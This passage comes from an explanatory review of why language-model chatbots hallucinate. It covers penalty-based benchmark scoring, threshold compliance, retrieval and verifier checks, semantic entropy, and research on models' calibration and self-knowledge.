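| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
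| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the mitigation lowered for every model. Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The second column subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and it implies that Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. For every hundred questions, then, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. Many users would prefer that result, but a company that reports accuracy as its main figure would see only a decline.

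With the rule stated, the mitigation raised the score in every case. When errors carried no penalty, though, abstaining could not help, so the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining no longer lowers the score. The mitigation also looks good under a hidden penalty of 1, so much of the benefit comes from the penalty itself. The open rubric lets the same test still measure plain accuracy without marking a model down for its usual caution.

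The models did worse at higher penalties. With the rule stated and a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without the mitigation, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have earned a higher score. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all but one comparison, but not nearly enough.

### Whether models follow the rule

Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot tells it how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, but they argue that tests with one measure a model's ability to adjust its caution to the stakes. That ability could be useful even if users never mention a threshold, because a company can put one in the instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation. But this will work only if models follow such instructions, and other researchers have found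 that they often don't.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Even when the stated penalty for wrong answers rose so high that a sensible test-taker would mostly abstain, the models still answered almost every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models effectively "penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt, and uses penalties in training instead.

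The most detailed test is in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which used the wording from the *Nature* paper on 12 versions of small open models, taken from three training stages of four model families. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But the added line did not make the models follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by less than one percentage point with the line and by about 5 points without it.

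Some individual decisions were inconsistent with following the rule. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the new threshold changed its confidence in the answer. One version made such choices on 40% of the questions, though the average was 13.5%.

To test whether the models understood the rule but lacked an estimate of their own chances of being right, Moon gave them one. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where a model that ignores the threshold scores 0 and one that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, the average was 0.04. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold still barely affected their decisions when they had to make them without this help.

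These models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, and Moon found that in three families the larger model responded more in this last test. That fits the *Nature* result, in which leading models responded to the threshold, but too weakly. So an open rubric seems better for measuring whether a model can adjust its caution than for making it do so. This doesn't refute the proposal, which is mainly about what developers should reward, but it means that adding a sentence to the prompt won't be enough.

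### Unequal errors and partly right answers

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an abbreviation is a small matter but overstating how many people a lift can carry is dangerous, and a single penalty treats the two alike. They argue that a stated penalty at least removes disagreement about what the test requires, and they accept that tests could one day check whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error is.

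Someone would still have to estimate how much harm each error does. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors with different costs, observes that an earlier method for weighting errors takes those costs as given and doesn't explain how to estimate them. It also cites cross-cultural research that separates how risky people think something is from how much risk they will accept. Two people could disagree about the right threshold for a medical question because they see the risk differently or because they will accept different amounts of it.

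Many answers aren't simply right, wrong or abstentions. A biography may contain forty true statements and two false ones. A careful expert might leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the questioner meant, or say "probably in the autumn". The OpenAI preprint calls its three categories a simplification, but defends them as better than two because they at least leave room for "I don't know". It also warns against too much precision, such as a chatbot saying it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

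This is a fair defence for short factual questions, where the three boxes work reasonably well. It is weaker for the long replies people often want from chatbots. A penalty for any falsehood in a biography would encourage a model to write very short biographies, and a penalty for each falsehood would require someone to decide what counts as one claim.

### Whether human raters are part of the cause

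Besides leaderboard scores, developers use ratings of a model's answers in post-training. If raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, the model will learn to answer confidently, and changing the leaderboards won't undo that.

OpenAI's preprint doesn't analyse this possibility, although it cites research in which training on human ratings reduced hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Such training could reduce those errors and still encourage confident guesses, since a rater who recognises a conspiracy theory will mark it down but may not know whether a confidently stated date is right.

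The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Moon, who compared each open model before and after the stage that trains it on preferred answers. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose in all four model families, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. A single adjustment that made all of a model's probabilities less extreme removed most of the resulting miscalibration, and the training had little effect on discrimination, which is how well those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. However, Moon compared successive stages of training and didn't vary the raters' preferences, so the study can't show that a preference for confident answers caused the increase in overconfidence.

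If raters' scoring also taught models to guess, the remedy would be the same as for tests, and raters would need instructions to score a confident error below an admission of not knowing. OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but as Kalai and colleagues note, the rules don't attach numbers to the ranking. Without numbers, nobody can say how sure a model should be before it answers.

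### What has changed in scoring since 2025

Some published scores now penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score, which adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than zero but not suitable for everything. They also note that Google reported plain accuracy on SimpleQA when it launched Gemini 3 in 2025, although the test's creators hadn't intended that use. Readers can't tell from such scores how either company marks answers during training.

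The clearest response came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Its paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cites the OpenAI preprint as a reason for building a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. The rubric is only partly open, because the instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. One drawback of negative marking is that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

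More importantly for the argument about incentives, the firm included the test in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to a low hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct.

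Suppose a model gets 1,200 of the 3,000 questions right, gets 900 wrong and declines 900. If it answers one of the declined questions, a mistake lowers its score about 1.4 times as much as a correct answer would raise it. By the formula for t, it should answer only if it is at least 59% sure. That figure depends on the model's record, but this model no longer gains by guessing blindly.

That holds only for this part of the index. The other eight tests make up 85% of the weight, and Artificial Analysis still grades answers on several of them as pass or fail, including a 1,000-question selection from Humanity's Last Exam. A wrong answer on those tests scores the same as no answer.

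## The view that reliability must come from checks outside the model

Better scoring may teach models to guess less, but supporters of the third view don't want to depend on it. They expect models to keep making mistakes, so they ask what safeguards could prevent those mistakes from hurting people. Engineers have long worked this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No single engine or sensor is nearly that reliable, so aircraft designers duplicate parts, compare their readings and limit the damage when one fails.

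Rabanser and colleagues apply the same thinking to AI agents. They describe the programmer who reviews a coding assistant's work as a "reliability backstop" and credit this review for the wide use of such assistants despite their mistakes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that once agents can draft research reports cheaply, "trust and auditability become the bottleneck", so every key claim should link to evidence that a reader can check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations "as inherent" and concentrates on helping lawyers find them.

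Relying on outside checks doesn't rule out improving the models, and Rabanser and colleagues also want developers to build more consistent agents. But in *New Paper*, an essay about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that agents doing high-stakes work on their own would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

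### What a check does to the error rate

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. It passes 20 wrong answers and 855 right ones, so about 2.3% of the answers that pass are wrong. The table shows the effect of adding a second check of the same quality. In the first case, its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original check, and in the second, it has exactly the same blind spots.

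| | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| One check | 855 | 20 | 88% | 2.3% |
| Two independent checks | 812 | 4 | 82% | 0.5% |
| Two identical checks | 855 | 20 | 88% | 2.3% |

Most real pairs of checks fall between the last two rows. If the second check catches a fifth of the errors the first missed, and still rejects 5% of the right answers, the selective risk falls only to 1.9%.

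By the same arithmetic, it takes four independent checks to get past 99.9% accuracy and six to reach 99.999%. Six checks would also reject about a quarter of the right answers, and whether that is worth it depends on the stakes. It is also hard to think of six independent checks for an ordinary question. The quality of the model still matters, because if half of its answers are wrong, a single check of this kind leaves 17% wrong.

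### Looking the answer up

The most common safeguard is retrieval. The chatbot searches the web or a private database, copies the passages it finds into the model's input, and writes an answer with links to them. This supplies facts that the model never learnt, and the links let a reader compare each claim with its source. But retrieval is a check only if a person or a program makes that comparison.

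Retrieval improves chatbots' accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% right, and GPT-5 got 85.0%. When the researchers switched search off for comparison, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

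These scores probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy. On another day's questions, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. BBC stories are also easier to find than most. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions as well as answering them, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 71.5% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had found a page on the right topic with different details. It had misread the correct page in only 3.3%. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but chatbots that found English-language pages instead gave those pages' figure of 10–12%. Checking citations misses this kind of error because the linked page supports the answer, even though it is the wrong source.

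Retrieval also protects poorly against mistakes in the question. When the researchers added a subtle false premise to each question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot. The worst chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45%. The toolkit published with the study defines a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user".

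The 45% includes answers with problems other than false statements. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, problems with sources 31% and missing context 14%, and one answer could have several. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%, because 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, against 15% to 24% for the others. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

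The study's design may have made sourcing look worse than it usually is. Each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to any of that material. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request may have caused this. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in how chatbots treat their journalism. But the design probably does not explain why Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

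These results are from May and June 2025. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, which suggests quick progress, although the two rounds used different versions of some chatbots. Polish researchers repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). The EBU was still using the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), when the answers behind it were more than a year old.

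The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained in the EBU study of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how common these are in longer reports. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

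Another model judged whether each claim was supported, and the standard was strict. A citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. An unsupported claim may also be true, so the rate of false claims is probably lower than these figures imply, but readers who check the links will often find that they don't confirm the claim. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suspect that models mix up their sources when they have too many to combine.

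Specialist databases don't eliminate hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh and colleagues, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real cases and statutes. LexisNexis had promised that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", yet the tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time, according to the paper on legal depositions. A tool can cite a real case that doesn't support its claim. These were 2024 products, and newer versions may be better. In medicine, Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and others in which 30–50% of individual statements may have lacked adequate support from their sources.

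Links also help only if people open them. In a Reuters Institute survey described in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source.

Even so, people would not necessarily do better with an ordinary search engine. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

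### Asking the same model again

Developers can also check a model with fewer resources, and without an outside source, by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the model is making up an answer, it will often make up a different one next time. The simplest version is the two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tested on four leading models.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described a finer measure, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. To decide whether two answers belong together, a language model judges whether each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

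semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about Australia's capital ten times, with replies such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". All ten replies mean the same thing, so they go into one group and the entropy is 0. If asked for a stranger's birthday ten times, it might give one date four times, another three times, a third twice and a fourth once, for an entropy of 1.28. Ten different dates would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. A developer can pick a threshold and have the chatbot decline to answer when the entropy is above it.

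Grouping by meaning makes this useful, because ten ways of saying "Canberra" would look like doubt if only their wording were compared. The method would probably have caught the three different birthdays that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai. It can't catch an error that the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception it has learnt as fact. It also raises false alarms when a question has many good answers. For example, a model asked ten times for a French novel may give ten different titles that are all right.

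A 2026 test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found both kinds of error. Its staff asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The answers were usually right. But when asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Repeated sampling would probably expose this inconsistency. Several also gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, a rate that the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. If an old web page caused a mistake like this, a chatbot can keep finding the page and repeating the figure, so its semantic entropy will be low even though the answer is wrong.

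### Asking a different model

A second model can act as a verifier. It receives the question, the proposed answer, and often the sources, then decides whether to accept the answer. This helps less when the two models make the same mistakes, and how often they do varies with the subject.

Evidence from the American midterm elections is encouraging. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbot services in which 13.9% of October's answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test didn't go through its website, but the testers found comparable results when they used the website. They also found that accuracy depended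 more on the chatbot than on the question. If so, a voter who got a wrong deadline from one chatbot would have had a good chance of getting the right one from another, though the voter couldn't have known from the disagreement alone which to believe.

Other errors are common to many models. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong substitutions in chatbots from all four companies they tested, probably because the same English-language pages tend to come up first in a search. In a separate Full Fact trial on false claims circulating online, most of the models tested wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, so a majority vote among them would have given the wrong answer. In some cases chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so the correction depended on a person having investigated the claim and published the result.

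Verifiers do much better when they have something to compare an answer with. When Suzgun and colleagues gave three models the correct answers and had them mark the chatbots' free-form replies, all three agreed on 94.7% of 850 items. When three models had to classify the causes of errors, they were unanimous only 54.5% of the time. Some of the drop is unsurprising because that task had eight categories instead of two verdicts, but it also required much more interpretation. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy in either case. Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that model judges favour longer answers and their own writing.

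A verifier can also check the wrong thing. In the Full Fact test, Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals in Britain for the first half of 2026. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316. That total wrongly included arrivals on 1 August, but a verifier that checked only the arithmetic would have passed the answer because the subtraction is correct.

### Running tests and checking proofs

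For some tasks, a computer can check a chatbot's answer without using a language model. If a chatbot writes a program to sort a list, a test can run it on sample lists and compare the results with the correct order. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the code looks or how confidently the chatbot presents it. But the test misses faults that the samples don't trigger, such as a crash on an empty list.

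Formal proof checkers don't have this gap. In a system such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. An invalid proof can pass only if the checker has a bug. In terms of the earlier table, the check catches all the wrong answers, so the selective risk is zero whatever the model's error rate. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts can still be useful, because the checker rejects the other 999 with little computation.

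The view is most convincing when answers are easy to check, and such cases also weaken one of the arguments that errors are inevitable. Xu and colleagues' list of problems that models can't always solve includes deciding whether some numbers in a set add up to a given total. If a model says yes and names the numbers, anyone can add them up. But if it says that no such numbers exist, no one knows a way to confirm that quickly in every case.

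Even an exact check can test the wrong thing. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem its author meant to prove. If someone wants a result about positive numbers but accidentally assumes that x is both above and below zero, any conclusion follows from that contradiction, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

Tests can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When the team kept only the other 26, the agents scored higher and their confidence matched their results better, because the full set had penalized some agents for being confident when they were right.

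### Questions with no answer key

Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked with a test suite. In the EBU study, excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" A checker can look up the number of host countries, but judging the other two answers requires deciding what a fair answer would include, and reasonable people differ on that. Factual questions can be difficult too. The death toll from the Myanmar earthquake kept changing, and 47% of answers about it had a significant issue.

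Measured error rates vary for the same reason. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. In the test that NPR described, 5.1% of all answers had a clear factual error. The two studies used different questions, chatbots and months, so the figures don't strictly conflict. But anyone building an automatic check for election answers would first have to choose between standards that may give error rates several times apart.

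Omissions are even harder to catch, because retrieval, sampling and verifier models mostly test what an answer says. A summary of a witness's testimony can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a crucial admission. The paper on legal depositions therefore aims to alert the lawyer to omissions as well as unsupported claims. But to be sure that nothing important is missing, someone has to read the whole testimony, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

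## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Every method of getting a chatbot to hold back requires a signal that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones before anyone has checked them. Without that signal, a model penalized for errors can only decline to answer at random, and human reviewers don't know which answers to check first.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 300 wrong, and withholds the 300 answers it is least confident in. The number of wrong answers among the remaining 700 depends on the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The figures below assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

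| AUROC | Wrong answers among the 700 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 210 | 30% |
| 0.56 | about 194 | 28% |
| 0.8 | about 120 | 17% |
| 0.95 | about 55 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

### Four places to look

The probability a model gives to its own output may indicate whether that output is correct. If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:", the probability of "B" as the next token can serve as the model's confidence in B. This works less well when the model answers in its own words, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability. Researchers can instead sample several answers and count how many agree. They can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true", which they call P(True).

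Another possible sign of error is in the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a question. Researchers fit a probe, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, to answers they have already marked right or wrong, then test it on new answers. This requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

Anyone can ask a chatbot for a confidence figure, but that figure is itself generated text, and a model may have learnt what such figures usually look like without learning when to lower them. Models also hedge unprompted, with words such as "I think" or "might". These hedges are the only signal available to someone who asks an ordinary question and reads the reply.

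### The early finding

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from a team at Anthropic, reported the first broadly encouraging results. The team tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave their answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and this calibration improved with size. But accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", so the models were better at comparing answers than at judging whether any of them was right.

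P(True) also worked when the models had examples to follow. With 20 examples, their probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers they rated above 50% were right much more often than their answers in general. Without examples, they tended to give probabilities near 50%. Showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

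Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
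| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

School maths was new to the model in both columns. A model trained only on trivia was very good at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly. It did not do much better than chance in story completion, where it gave itself a low chance of success on nearly every question. This is a serious weakness in a chatbot because people can ask it about anything.

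A model could also predict its own successes well by judging how hard a question is for anyone, without any knowledge of itself. To test this, the researchers compared two equally capable models trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so there was some self-knowledge.

They also looked briefly at models that had been through reinforcement learning from human ratings. These models seemed very poorly calibrated, but a single adjustment that made all the probabilities less extreme largely fixed this. Moon's later comparison of open models before and after such training had similar results. An adjustment like this doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't improve discrimination. If it is enough to fix the probabilities, the training has made them too extreme but kept the information about which answers are more likely to be right.

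### Whether confidence affects the decision to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model uses its confidence when deciding whether to answer. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each. They first required it to answer every question and recorded the probability it gave to each choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the difficulty of the question did.

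To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to decline a question, researchers changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured its answer over declining and 25 on which it did so only weakly, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked through 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

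This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but the result is less surprising than it may look. The two groups of questions differed in how much more likely Gemma was to answer than to decline, so adding the difference between them was always likely to make it answer more. Gemma had also answered all 50 questions correctly, so the researchers were not comparing questions it could answer with questions it couldn't.

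The intervention made Gemma answer fewer questions, but it hardly helped Gemma avoid the ones it would get wrong. Its answers were right 53.7% of the time when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% of the time when it answered only 33.5%. A probe of its activations just before it answered had an AUROC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

GPT-4o had a much better signal, with an AUROC of 0.90, but used it poorly. Adding a fifth option, to decline, raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had instead withheld the same number of its original answers, starting with the least confident, at least 81% of the rest would have been right. Some of the shortfall may be because the added option also changed which of the four answers GPT-4o ranked highest on 18% of the questions.

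In a last test, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be to answer. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, unlike most of the small models in Moon's study, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident in an answer, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The original instruction hardly affected Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for chatbots that work through a problem before replying.

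### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Whether a model answers a question may depend on something simpler than an estimate of how likely it is to be right, such as whether a name is familiar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, gives an answer. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and worked out which features strengthen or suppress others.

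When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. Michael Jordan's name activates a different group, for known names and answers, which suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named sports, including chess, apparently at random.

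The same mechanism can produce a hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study and a less familiar name, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, even though the model apparently hadn't learned what he had written. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

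These are case studies of one small model, and the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to alter the features much more strongly than the model normally does, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. So they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

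Still, other models also seem to mistake familiarity for knowledge. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the fame of each question's subject and with whether the model had known the fact in an earlier test. GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with knowledge. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.39. Among obscure subjects, knowledge of the fact accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the models' confidence.

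This would make a chatbot most misleading on obscure facts about famous people, whose names appear often in its training data, while the fact in question may appear only once or not at all.

### More confidence in its own answers

A model's activations contain some information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence leaves out. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on factual questions, the best probes of open models' activations separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the models stated after answering, with an AUROC about 0.10 higher.

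A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other it was part of the user's message. The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and later GPT-5.2.

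On average, the open models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2 the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer.

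The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including options it would never have chosen. Sensible probabilities for the four would add up to 100%. Instead, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user. So the models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about text in their own part of the conversation.

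The paper's suggested remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. This improved calibration, but it will help separate right answers from wrong ones only if confidence falls more for the wrong ones. That happened with one group of wrong answers, which the models rated as high as 60% likely to be right when presented as their own, but near zero when presented as the user's. Overall, though, confidence differed little between right and wrong answers.

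### How informative the stated figure is

A small test of newer models gave much better results. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 100 trivia questions, then excluded one whose answer was disputed. The table gives the AUROC of three signals.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
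|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of being right, requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

By this measure, both models could tell very well when they were likely to be wrong. But DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight. If DeepSeek had made one more, with greater confidence than in any of its right answers, its first figure would have fallen from 0.956 to about 0.86. The results also depended on the marking, since the automatic grader wrongly failed four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's, and the researchers had to correct those marks.

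Agreement between answers did worst because the models repeated some of their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. When Meyer and colleagues rephrased the request for confidence without changing its meaning or the answer, the confidence moved across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers. If a company used such a threshold to decide which answers to show, the phrasing would affect some of those decisions.

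Other studies rank the signals differently. On questions about tables of data, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) was close to useless in all three models it tested, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.61. Asking Gemini to state its confidence as a number gave 0.81. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between answers was more informative than stated confidence, the reverse of Meyer and colleagues' result.

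That study used a standard way of splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here, a is the share of answers that are right. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from a. The earlier example of a model that always gives 70% confidence has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In the study, stated confidence, agreement and an internal signal each had a calibration error of about 4 percentage points, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

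A model may also be able to judge its answer after writing it, even if it couldn't predict whether it would get the question right. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before and after solving mathematics problems. Its confidence beforehand distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but its confidence afterwards did better (0.79). The improvement was modest for factual recall, probably because a model has little to check after writing down a remembered date. An instruction to answer only when confident may therefore work better if the model drafts an answer first.

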